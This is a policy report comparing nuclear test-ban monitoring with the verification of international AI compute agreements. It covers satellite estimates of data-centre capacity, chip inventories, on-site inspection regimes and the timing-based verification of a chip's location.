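The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions, and its members are building a permanent network, the International Monitoring System, to check compliance. When complete, it will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries, according to Alaska Native News. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), had certified 307 of these 337 facilities by February 2026.

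RBC's *Как США со ссылкой на Россию и КНР обосновали мощность ядерных тестов* (2026) gives the number of stations of each type:

| Type of station | Number planned | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 170 | Waves in the ground |
| Radionuclide | 80 | Radioactive material in the air |
| Infrasound | 60 | Very low-pitched sound in the air |
| Hydroacoustic | 11 | Sound in the oceans |

Each station has to be online at least 98 per cent of the time, which allows about a week of downtime a year. The stations sign their data digitally, and the centre in Vienna shares the data with all the states that have signed the treaty. The network has detected all six tests that North Korea declared, according to the CTBTO.

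The treaty has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 states whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. They include the United States, China and, since 2023, Russia, which withdrew its ratification to match the American position. Russia still finished its part of the network in December 2023, after the withdrawal. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) reports that Russia's share is 31 stations and one laboratory, second only to that of the United States. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview with Chernenko, the CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, said that Russia was still running its stations and sending their data to Vienna. Russian specialists operate the stations, an arrangement the West rejected in 1958. It is easier to accept now because the data are signed and analysts can compare them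 with recordings from other countries.

Russia has several plausible reasons to carry on. In return for data from 32 facilities it gets data from the whole network, including stations near American and Chinese test sites. This matters to Moscow, because President Putin has said that Russia will test if the United States does. Hosting a seismic station also gives away fairly little, since stations abroad already record any large explosion in Russia. The data help with earthquake monitoring and tsunami warnings, so scientists have a reason to defend the stations. (Equipment for monitoring AI data centres might have no comparable civilian use.)

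It probably also helps that Russia sends its data to an international organisation, which it can do without appearing to submit to Washington. Russian officials present the completed network as proof that Russia remains committed to the treaty, and they blame the United States for the treaty's failure to enter into force. This doesn't show which reason matters most, but stopping the data would damage Russia's case against the United States.

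Several Russian radionuclide stations stopped sending data to Vienna in August 2019, after an explosion at a Russian missile range on the White Sea released radiation. Russia said that transmission was voluntary, and some of the missing data arrived later. Radionuclide stations are harder to replace from outside the country than seismic ones, because radioactive material has to drift abroad on the wind and becomes diluted on the way. Years of routine data from Russia are therefore weak evidence that it would keep every station running after a secret test, when it would have most to hide.

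### The tremors near Lop Nor

In 2026 the network faced a dispute about a possible test by China. On 6 February Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. Eleven days later his colleague Christopher Yeaw said that a station of the international network at Makanchi in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor in the area of Lop Nor, the Chinese test site. Yeaw called the signal "entirely not consistent with an earthquake", according to TASS's *US Department of State claims that Russia, China conducted nuclear tests* (2026). China rejected the accusation as baseless and, RBC reports, accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own testing.

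The CTBTO's statement of 17 February said its network had detected "two very small seismic events", 12 seconds apart, but did not confirm that there had been a test. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. Floyd said nobody could assess their cause with confidence from this data alone. The positions given in the statement are nearly 60 kilometres apart, so either the events had separate sources or the location estimates were off by tens of kilometres.

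The 500-tonne figure does not rule out a larger, muffled explosion. American officials said China had used decoupling, the cavity method that Latter analysed in 1959.

The two formulas from the 1959 dispute show how uncertain the yield would be. For a magnitude of 2.75, the American formula gives about 126 tons and the Soviet one about 7 tons, assuming no decoupling. If the explosion took place in a cavity that reduced its apparent yield tenfold, the true figures would be about 1,260 and 70 tons. These are only rough illustrations, because both formulas are old and come from larger explosions elsewhere. They also assume that the tremor was an explosion, which is disputed.

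Better analysis might still find more in the recordings. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, considers whether an explosion was too small for the network to detect, the data centre missed it, or there was no explosion. He searched for weak events from that day using waveform cross-correlation, which compares a recording with the wave patterns of known events and can find signals buried in noise. It works best where analysts already have good examples of events from the same area.

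The shared network settled part of the argument. The United States relied on a station outside China whose data other governments could obtain, and the CTBTO could publicly confirm that the signals existed. The remaining disagreement was over what the signals meant. If the United States had relied only on secret data, others might never have been able to judge that disagreement.

Yeaw argued that a ban becomes "basically a fig leaf" if states can test below the detection threshold. Floyd accepts that there is a large gap between zero and 500 tonnes. The network's designers aimed for a threshold of 1,000 tonnes. Floyd expects further improvement, but he told Chernenko that the system would never detect explosions close to zero. For such small explosions, the treaty relies on confidence-building measures, consultations between governments and, as a last resort, on-site inspection.

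An inspection team could look for evidence at Lop Nor that seismometers can't provide, but the treaty allows inspections only once it is in force. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, were rehearsing an inspection in Namibia.

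## What can be seen of a rival's AI computing from outside?

The largest AI data centres are easy to photograph from space. They can cover as much land as dozens of football pitches, and nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat, which large cooling machines usually release outdoors. A verifier can study them with satellites, trade records and espionage. These are national technical means, like the seismic stations outside the Soviet Union, so the inspected state can't stop the monitoring by expelling inspectors or cutting a cable. With these sources, a verifier can estimate fairly well how much computing a known site could do, but it is much harder to find out what the site actually does.

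### Estimating power from the cooling equipment

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of AI data centres, which it compiles from satellite images and documents. Epoch AI's *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish these sites from warehouses and factories: cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Cooling is the most useful for measurement. Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate each unit's capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate

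IT power = capacity per unit × number of units / cooling overhead.

IT power is the electricity that goes to the computers, and the overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies.

One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model estimated the building's cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), which almost exactly matched a permit document. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, its estimates were 77 to 118 per cent of that figure. The comparison is partly circular, because the analysts had tuned the model on the same reference data. They also give a more cautious error range, in which an estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time.

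Misidentifying equipment can cause larger errors. When the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the model estimated 1,500 MW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The model does not work on Amazon's standard data centres because they have no obvious fans outside, although a single centre can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

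Satellite images can also show whether a site is running. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia from October 2023, when builders began clearing the land, to August 2026, when a third building was operating. The analysts looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and for coloured streaks on the fans. A satellite records different colours at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves streaks in the image.

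Satellite images can contradict a declaration. In April 2025 a company in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of its new data centre in Ajman were complete. An image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, according to the Federation of American Scientists' study *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky. Thermal cameras also work at night and measure heat directly. In March 2026, the British company SatVu launched its second thermal satellite, which can resolve details of about 3.5 metres. The company told DataCentreNews UK that a future group of satellites could revisit a site up to 20 times a day. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres because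 the heat is difficult to mask. But a cryptocurrency mine that uses the same amount of power gives off just as much heat.

### What could 100 megawatts compute?

Suppose a verifier has estimated a site's IT power at 100 MW. To convert this into operations, it needs to know how much power each chip uses and how fast the chip is.

Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, provides current figures. It had about 770,000 chips and drew nearly 1,000 MW in July 2026, according to *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026). That is about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including the chip's share of the other computer equipment. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts Horinger's computing capacity at 7 per cent of that of Colossus 2, which implies an average of about 3 × 10^15 operations a second for each chip in Memphis. The calculation for the 100 MW site is then:

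1. Chips: 100,000 kilowatts / 1.3 kilowatts ≈ 77,000.
2. Peak speed: 77,000 × 3 × 10^15 ≈ 2.3 × 10^20 operations a second.
3. Total for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak speed: 2.3 × 10^20 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 ≈ 7 × 10^26 FLOP.

The site could therefore complete the 3 × 10^25 FLOP training run from the start of the report in about four days.

The result assumes that the chips work with 8-bit numbers, as Epoch AI believes most of the largest training runs do. Chips are slower with longer numbers. If the same site used Nvidia's older H100 chips with 16-bit numbers, at about 1.4 kilowatts and 10^15 operations a second per chip, it would reach only about 2 × 10^26 operations. An agreement with a FLOP threshold would have to specify which number format it counts.

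The type of chip matters almost as much, and satellite images don't show it. Epoch AI usually infers it from who owns the site and when it opened. The table gives the capacity of four real sites, each scaled to 100 MW, in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed. The figures come from the Colossus 2 calculation, the Horinger page, and Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Google Omaha*.

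| Site used for the ratio | Chips | H100-equivalents per 100 MW | FLOP in 90 days at 40 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horinger, China | Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 48,000 | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| Ulanqab, China | Huawei Ascend 910C | 56,000 | 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Omaha, United States | Several generations of Google chips | 84,000 | 5.2 × 10^26 |
| Colossus 2, United States | Not specified | about 115,000 | about 7 × 10^26 |

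A verifier that guessed the wrong chips could misjudge the site's computing by a factor of more than two, in addition to its error on power. If the site also ran at full speed instead of 40 per cent, the total would be two and a half times as high. The calculation still gives a useful upper limit on how much computing the site could do.

The calculation cannot show what the site did, because counting fans does not distinguish training models from running finished ones for users (inference). Sites in the same region may be used for either. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia and use them for inference. It has no current plans to train models there, according to people familiar with the matter cited by TechNode (2026). VNET, which operates the Ulanqab campus in the same region, has said that its site handles requests related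 to training. The owner and user of the chips at Ulanqab are also uncertain, and Epoch AI names ByteDance only as a possibility for both.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Most of these results come from sites that analysts already knew about. Epoch AI's database covered 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity when it launched in November 2025 (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, 2025). By 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because the project concentrates on large, recent sites and has covered the United States most thoroughly.

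Analysts usually begin a search with a tip. After reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched images of the county for cleared land and recognised the company's building style. FAS doubts that analysts could find even very large data centres without first knowing roughly where to look, because the buildings may be too generic. Intelligence agencies have better satellites and more staff, so they can probably do better than these public projects.

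Software could narrow the search. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) describes a model trained on public information about data centres to pick out those built for AI. Few sites were confirmed as built for AI, and any of the others might have been used for it too, so the training method treats the others as unlabelled. The paper uses the model only to screen for likely candidates, so an analyst would still have to check each one.

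Satellites can also detect pollution from a data centre's power plant. NASA's TEMPO instrument detected nitrogen oxides from the gas-fired plant that supplies Colossus 2. The plant is about 1.5 kilometres from the data centre, and each TEMPO pixel covers 2 by 4.5 kilometres. The method works for a site with its own large gas plant but would miss one powered by a distant nuclear or hydroelectric station. TEMPO observes only North America, so a verifier watching China would need a different instrument.

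Electricity data could reveal a site that looks ordinary from above, and Wasil and colleagues suggest that a verifier could obtain grid data through espionage. But many legitimate users also draw large amounts of power. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification methods, puts the demand of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 MW. It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above that level, which is probably an undercount. At 1 MW, the candidates also include hospitals, supermarkets and cold stores. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that even a meter inside the data centre would detect only a regular cycle of power use, which other work can also produce.

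Like the early seismic assessments, these results mostly describe activity that people carried out openly. None of them is a detection rate for sites that a government was trying to hide.

### Counting chips before they disappear

A verifier can also estimate how many AI chips its rival has and compare the total with the number declared. The undeclared stock should equal

chips made + chips imported − chips exported − chips scrapped − chips declared.

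Every term has an error, and a small percentage of a large stock is a lot of computing. Epoch AI estimated that customers worldwide had received about 15 million H100-equivalents by late 2025. A 1 per cent error in a total that size would be 150,000 H100-equivalents, nearly twice the capacity of Horinger. A 10,000-chip training run would need less than 0.1 per cent of the total.

Production is easier to estimate when one scarce component limits it. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory mounted beside the processor, so the memory supply limits how many chips can be finished. Epoch AI projects that Nvidia's usable supply will be 73 times Huawei's in 2026 and 11 times in 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. This upper limit therefore remains useful even if there is heavy smuggling,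 but it is far too high to rule out a single prohibited run.

Customs records can show unusual shipments of chips, and banks can report large purchases. Wasil and colleagues point to Blue Lantern, an American programme that checks the buyers and uses of exported military equipment before and after delivery. These methods rely on the countries that sell chips and process payments, so they can continue without the buyer's help. They become less useful as the inspected state makes more of its own chips and memory.

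A chip count also doesn't show how the chips are used. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which tries to estimate the Chinese total from outside, argues that the United States needs a way to identify the customers of computing services to enforce its existing policies.

### Published records and stolen ones

Many satellite estimates depend on documents that the inspected state could stop publishing. For the Horinger campus, Epoch AI used company disclosures, a local government notice that one building was complete, and the reported number of server racks in use in the area. Without these, analysts could still estimate the campus's power, but their chip count would be less reliable. At a site in Texas, where analysts had six sources, estimates of total power per building ranged from 139 to 190 MW.

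Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, break into computer networks and recruit human sources to learn what governments do not publish. A successful break-in could reveal the training software itself, which no satellite can do. Harack and colleagues accept that such operations can uncover important information but think they are unlikely to give reliable, continuing access to the details of every computation in a rival's data centres. The verifier may also be unable to publish its evidence without showing the rival which computer or person to investigate. If it withholds the evidence, other governments would have to take its accusation on trust.

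None of these methods uses monitoring equipment installed under the agreement, so disconnection removes little more than suspension does. No AI agreement has gone through either stage, and the effects in the table are inferences from what each method depends on.

| Method | After suspension or disconnection | In armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Optical and thermal images | Continue | Satellites may be jammed or attacked, and sellers may withhold images |
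| Electricity estimates | Continue from images, but grid data become harder to obtain | Damage and emergency generators distort the figures |
| Chip accounting | Continues where suppliers cooperate, with growing error on domestic output | Older counts remain, but the whereabouts of chips become less certain |
| Open sources | Shrink as the government restricts publication | Secrecy and propaganda make them unreliable |
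| Intelligence collection | Continues against a more cautious target | Continues at greater risk, with military targets taking priority |

Wasil and colleagues propose a written promise not to interfere with remote sensing, like the one in the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow. This could protect the satellites for a while, but a government that repudiated the whole agreement might no longer consider itself bound by the promise.

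### Where the comparison with seismology fails

A prohibited training run may look the same from outside as a permitted one, because both may use the same chips, draw the same power and give off the same heat. The prohibited run is illegal only because its total computation exceeds a limit set by the agreement. For example, an agreement could allow three runs of 10^25 FLOP but prohibit a single run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the cooling towers would look the same in both cases. An explosion is easier to tell from an earthquake, because the two release energy in different ways and so produce different seismic waves.

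The monitoring network for nuclear tests also has a detection threshold that suits its task reasonably well, since most Cold War weapons had yields far above 500 tonnes. The FAS study concentrates on data centres of at least 50 to 100 MW, but a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP over 90 days would need only about 4 MW with the chips in Memphis, or 10 MW with those at Horinger. A run of 10^27 FLOP over the same period would need about 140 or 340 MW. Satellites are therefore much more useful for an agreement that restricts only the very largest runs, if each run stays at one site.

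Background activity is also a worse problem for monitoring computing than for detecting nuclear tests. Seismologists can rule out most earthquakes because they are too deep or too far out to sea, but there is no comparable way to rule out the hundreds of large data centres doing legal work. Unlike the number of earthquakes, this background keeps growing. Epoch AI found that the IT power of the largest site had doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

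Outside observation of AI does have one advantage over seismology, which is earlier warning. A seismometer records nothing until the weapon explodes, but satellites can follow a data centre for many months before anyone uses it. At Horinger, twenty months passed between the start of land clearing and the opening of the first building. If the inspected state then misuses a finished site, however, there may be no outside signal to show when the violation happened. A verifier might learn of an illegal training run only when its rival releases the model, whereas a seismic record gives the time of a test to within seconds.

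### When physical size reveals less

A site's size is also becoming a less reliable guide to its computing capacity. In September 2026, Google's Omaha site had an estimated capacity equivalent to 199,000 H100 chips, with 237 MW of power. Epoch AI projects that it will reach the equivalent of 904,000 H100s, with 395 MW, by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would rise to about four and a half times its 2026 level while power rose by two-thirds, largely because of newer chips inside the buildings.

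*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), MIRI's full report, estimates that chip performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If better algorithms also halved the operations needed for a given model each year, the power needed would fall by a factor of 3.2 a year, or about ten in two years. A model that once required a 100 MW site could then come from a 10 MW one. The halving is only an illustration, but any such trend makes dangerous work possible at smaller sites, which are harder to notice.

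Distributed training also makes a rival's AI computing harder to detect from outside, because no single site needs to be large. It does not reduce the total number of chips or eliminate the need for electricity, so it undermines national chip counts less than satellite searches. But in a country with a large legal AI industry, a national total would not reveal a prohibited run spread across many sites. MIRI concludes that indirect methods are hard to make reliable against a state trying to defeat them, and recommends research on secure chips instead.

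### The case for watching anyway

The evidence supports Harack and colleagues' judgement that unilateral verification is of limited use for checking computations. They also consider it crucial for making false declarations risky. A state that leaves a 300 MW campus out of its declaration must expect a rival to photograph it. Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open sources only as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification, but several of those layers need equipment or interviews that a hostile government can refuse.

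After a suspension, the verifier would start from the last inspected list of sites and update it from images. Its record of large campuses would go out of date slowly because new ones take so long to build, but its record of the chips inside existing halls would go out of date much faster, since the owner can replace them without changing the roof.

The choice of rule therefore affects how much of an agreement a verifier can still check after a breakdown. Wasil and colleagues treat unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs as separate violations. Rivals that expected to lose access to each other's sites could limit training runs and also the number or power of large data centres. The limit on data centres would be cruder and would also restrict harmless computing, but each side could still check much of the other's compliance with it by satellite.

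## What do data-centre inspections leave behind once inspectors are expelled?

Inspectors inside a data centre can see which chips are in the racks, how many there are and how the cables connect them, none of which satellites can see. MIRI points out that governments could start such inspections almost at once with existing technology, but would first need a detailed agreement on access. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft of one. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require monitoring of every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the training limit, so the draft allows smaller clusters to stay outside the declared sites.

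### From the register to the gate

Under the draft, each state has 120 days to gather its clusters into declared sites and send a register of them to a joint technical body. The register lists the chips' location, type, quantity and serial numbers and describes the links between them. Each state must update its register at least every 90 days.

Inspectors then compare the register with the racks. Checking a million chips one by one would take a very long time, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes looking for a random sample instead. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing, a sample of n chips will reveal a gap with probability

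1 − (1 − f)^n.

A sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of exposing a host that has removed 1 per cent of its chips, and 29 are enough if it has removed 10 per cent. The inspectors have to match serial numbers, because otherwise the host could show them the same chips at two sites. But they draw the sample from the register, so it can't reveal chips that the host never registered.

The inspectors would also examine chips for tampering and seal the racks. A seal shows that someone has opened a rack but does not stop them. Between visits, the inspectors' own cameras would show whether anyone was adding, removing or modifying chips, and both sides would monitor what passed through the gates.

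Gate monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. They could weigh the larger vehicles and sometimes X-ray them, but could not enter the factory. The arrangement outlasted the Soviet Union, though relations were mostly improving during those years. Missiles were also easier to monitor than AI chips are, since a missile needs a large truck and a person can carry a chip.

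The draft treaty requires continuous on-site verification. A state would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any chips, wait for approval and let inspectors watch the transfer. Broken chips would count as working until the technical body certified their destruction, which would prevent a host from reporting working chips as scrap. To make short-notice visits practical, the draft suggests that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster within 12 hours from an international airport.

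### Access in place of technology

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that physical access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready yet. For example, a chip that reports its own location needs a private key that no government can extract, but an inspector can find the chip in its rack.

Access could also help limit training without exposing secret code. In one proposal from the same report, engineers divide a data centre into pods of about 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links between pods. The slow links can carry the text that users exchange with a finished model, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train one model efficiently across many pods. Inspectors only have to check the networking equipment, with the help of cameras.

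Scher and colleagues expect sufficiently secure chips to take another two to five years. Until then, they think states will probably have to accept continuous on-site monitoring or switch off their existing chips.

Using access to solve technical problems makes verification depend on the host's permission. The argument for doing so is convincing while relations are good, and it explicitly assumes strong political will. Once the inspectors had left and the cameras were off, technicians could replace the slow links with fast ones, and nobody outside the building would see any difference.

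### The day after the expulsion

The verifier keeps its records. Under the draft, the technical body passes all its information to both the United States and China, so each would still have a copy of the other's register if the agreement broke down. If a registered chip later turned up on the black market, its serial number would show which site it came from.

Floor plans and inventories also make satellite images more useful. An analyst who knows which chips a hall contained at the last visit does not have to guess their type. The inspectors will also remember who ran each system and how the staff logged their work, so the verifier knows whom to ask for if interviews become possible again. (A spy would value the same knowledge, which is one reason for a host to resist inspections.)

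Other evidence stops at once. A seal is useful only if somebody checks it, and inspectors can no longer observe new deliveries. Cameras may keep transmitting during a suspension if the host leaves them connected, but the verifier can't send anyone to repair them. Once the cameras are disconnected, the verifier can only hope to recover stored recordings later.

The draft's emergency measure also depends on inspectors. If nobody can verify what certain chips are doing, their owner must switch them off, and inspectors or approved equipment must keep confirming that they are off. A thermal satellite might show that a large hall had cooled, but probably not that the host had restarted a few rows of racks.

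For an agreement on training runs, the worst loss is knowledge of how the chips are used, which is out of date within a day. One million declared chips, at the speed assumed at the start of the report, could complete a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP in about 21 hours. The verifier's knowledge of the number of chips lasts for months.

### How an inventory goes out of date

Nuclear inspectors use the term "continuity of knowledge" for an unbroken chain of evidence about an inventory. They count the material once, then rely on seals, cameras and transfer records to show that nothing has changed since. If the chain breaks, as it has for Iran's enriched uranium, they have to establish the inventory again.

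Returning inspectors could easily recheck the registered AI chips by sampling a few hundred of them, but they would also have to find any chips that had arrived while they were away, which would be harder.

Suppose inspectors have verified a stock of one million chips and then have to leave. The verifier believes up to 20,000 undeclared chips a month could enter the country or come out of its factories. After five months, a hidden cluster could have 100,000 chips, enough to complete the 3 × 10^25 FLOP run in under nine days. The 100,000 figure is an upper limit, and the true number may be zero, but the verifier can no longer rule the cluster out.

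The time until that point is

t = (C − E) / u,

where C is the size of hidden cluster that worries the verifier, E is the number of chips that the original inventory may have missed, and u is the monthly inflow that the verifier can't trace. The five months assume a perfect inventory. If it missed 50,000 chips, the margin falls to two and a half months. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China by 2025. A verifier that could not locate even the smaller number would have no margin from the start.

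Tracking imports through the suppliers' records reduces u. The table assumes that the verifier can account for 90 per cent of possible imports this way but for none of domestic production.

| Possible sources of 20,000 chips a month | Chips it can't trace each month | Months until 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All imported | 2,000 | 50 |
| 15,000 imported, 5,000 made at home | 6,500 | about 15 |
| All made at home | 20,000 | 5 |

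Import tracking could therefore extend the margin from five months to more than four years, but only against a state that can't make its own chips. The 90 per cent figure is also optimistic if smuggling is close to the scale that Scher and colleagues suggest.

Another weakness of the calculation is that it assumes the million registered chips stay where they are. With no inspectors at the gates, the host could move 100,000 of them to other buildings. Power use at the declared sites would fall by about 10 per cent, which is well within the error of satellite estimates, and the host could hide even that drop by installing new chips in the empty racks.

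A large cluster would still be hard to hide in one place. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and one with 10,000 probably fairly easy. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect serious difficulty below 100. A state that wanted to cheat carefully would therefore split 100,000 chips among a hundred or more small sites and accept slower training, so the inventory and the satellite search are more effective together than separately.

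### Who can refuse an inspection?

A host does not have to expel anyone to stop an inspection. How easily it can refuse depends on the kind of visit:

| Visit | Place and timing | How the host can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Declared sites, on an agreed schedule | It has to break the schedule openly, or delay visas |
| Short-notice | Declared sites, within hours or days | It can blame a safety problem or a missing escort |
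| Challenge | Any suspected site, after a request | It can block the request, or say that the site holds military secrets |

Routine visits are the hardest to refuse without attracting attention, but they give the host the most time to prepare. Short-notice visits are better at detecting hidden hardware than hidden computation, because clearing a hall of thousands of chips takes days, while an operator can stop a training run and start a permitted task almost immediately. Delaying inspectors at the gate for a few hours may be enough to remove the evidence, and they may never learn whether the excuse for the delay was genuine.

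Challenge inspections matter most for undeclared sites, and they are the easiest to block. The draft would give inspectors access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country. But an executive council must approve each inspection by consensus. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory before a team set out. A rule that inspections go ahead unless both members object would remove this veto, but guards could still refuse inspectors entry at the site.

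Even without a veto, governments may be reluctant to request an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write in their 2026 analysis for Uppsala University that challenge inspections have historically gone unused when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. They propose that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. A worldwide monitoring network would look for this activity in electricity data, chip exports, cloud use and readings that operators supply voluntarily.

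This would make it politically easier to start an inspection, and harder for a host that refused to dismiss the request as a rival's invention. But the trigger has to be very accurate. If the network checked 500 sites every week and wrongly flagged one check in a hundred, it would raise 260 false alarms a year, many times the 20 inspections per country that the draft allows. A less sensitive trigger would produce fewer alarms, but a cheat could learn to stay just below it. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge that the triggers still need to be calibrated.

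The network would also lose much of its data in a breakdown, since a hostile host can withhold its electricity figures and voluntary readings. Supplying countries would still provide export records, and satellite images could replace some of the missing data. An automatic trigger is therefore most useful when relations are strained, while governments still admit inspectors but hesitate to accuse each other.

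### Preparing while relations are good

The age of the last verified inventory matters a lot. If inspectors checked it only when each 90-day update fell due, it could be three months old on the day they had to leave. In the example, the host could have hidden 60,000 chips by then, leaving only two of the five months. Monthly checks would leave at least four months. Continuous monitoring would do better still if the verifier received the results daily and did not have to collect them from the site.

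Slowing the inflow has the same effect as starting with a larger margin. The draft would let the executive council limit annual chip production, partly to prevent a state that left the treaty from quickly building a large stock. Halving the untraceable inflow in the example would double the margin to ten months.

Inspectors can also use their access to map places that are not data centres. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting aluminium smelters, which draw comparable amounts of power, to check that nobody has converted one. Dated photographs and floor plans of such sites would later help analysts recognise new cooling units or building work in satellite images. Records of empty halls at declared sites would also help, since a host could add chips there without constructing anything.

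Monitoring equipment that works without visits has to be installed before a dispute begins. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 400 radiation detectors and other sensors around the world. Inspectors or engineers would similarly have to fit secure monitoring devices to existing AI chips. If a state waited for signs of trouble, the host might no longer allow the installation.

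The nationality of the inspectors may matter too. In the 33 treaties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues analysed, states almost always did their own inspecting under bilateral agreements, while nearly half of the multilateral arrangements relied on an institution's inspectors. A government that expelled Americans during a dispute with Washington might let an international team stay, much as Russia still sends seismic data to Vienna. The draft would have American and Chinese inspectors approve the larger permitted training runs in person, so this part of the system is especially vulnerable to a dispute between the two countries.

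An international inspectorate would have trouble keeping its experts. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons agency also limits its staff to seven years, and already loses expertise as a result. Unless inspectors keep detailed files on each site, much of what they learned about its layout and procedures could be lost before inspectors are allowed back.

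## Can AI chips report their location and use from a hostile state?

AI chips could reduce the need for inspectors if they could prove their identity, rough location and past computations over a network. Such reports might continue even if inspections were suspended, because the verifier would not need anyone in the building. But a hostile government would control the chips and could unplug them or try to extract their cryptographic keys.

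### Measuring distance with a clock

Satellite navigation seems the obvious way to locate a chip, but the signals may not reach equipment inside a data centre, and a cheat can fake them for about $200, according to IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. The paper, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends timing a message instead, because no host can make a signal travel faster than light. The method has four steps:

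1. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a new random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with the private key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature with the chip's public key.
4. The verifier multiplies the elapsed time by the signal's highest possible speed, then halves the result because the signal went there and back.

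If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled for at most 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km a second, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. Radio and laser signals travel through the air at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, 300,000 km a second, so a cautious verifier would use a limit of 1,500 km. The chip also needs time to sign its reply, and each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the limit for fibre.

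One server can place the chip somewhere inside a circle around it, and several servers can narrow this to the area where their circles overlap. Suppose two servers 1,600 km apart both receive replies in 10 milliseconds. Given the speed of light in fibre, the chip must be in a lens-shaped area between them, about 400 km wide and 1,200 km long.

A host can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but it can't make the chip seem nearer, because the chip can't sign the server's random number before it arrives. A fast reply to a server in Malaysia therefore proves that the chip is not in Beijing, but a slow reply doesn't rule out any location, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

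The verifier loses this guarantee if it assumes a lower speed. Internet traffic takes indirect routes and waits at busy equipment, so a verifier might assume that a reply taking 10 milliseconds normally comes from within 500 km. A host could return replies faster than expected by using dark fibre, spare cable that it reserves for its own traffic, and so make a chip 1,000 km away appear to be within 500 km. IAPS regards this as a real weakness against technically advanced adversaries. A verifier facing a rival state should therefore use the physical limit and accept the larger circle.

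Estimates of the method's precision vary widely. IAPS gives a range of about 10 to 1,000 km. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for a US law on the subject, claims a median accuracy of about 100 km. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites a Georgetown University estimate of about 32 km at best. Any of the better figures would usually be enough to tell which country a smuggled chip is in. An agreement on declared data centres needs greater precision, because a host could move chips to a hidden hall across the city without clearly changing the delay.

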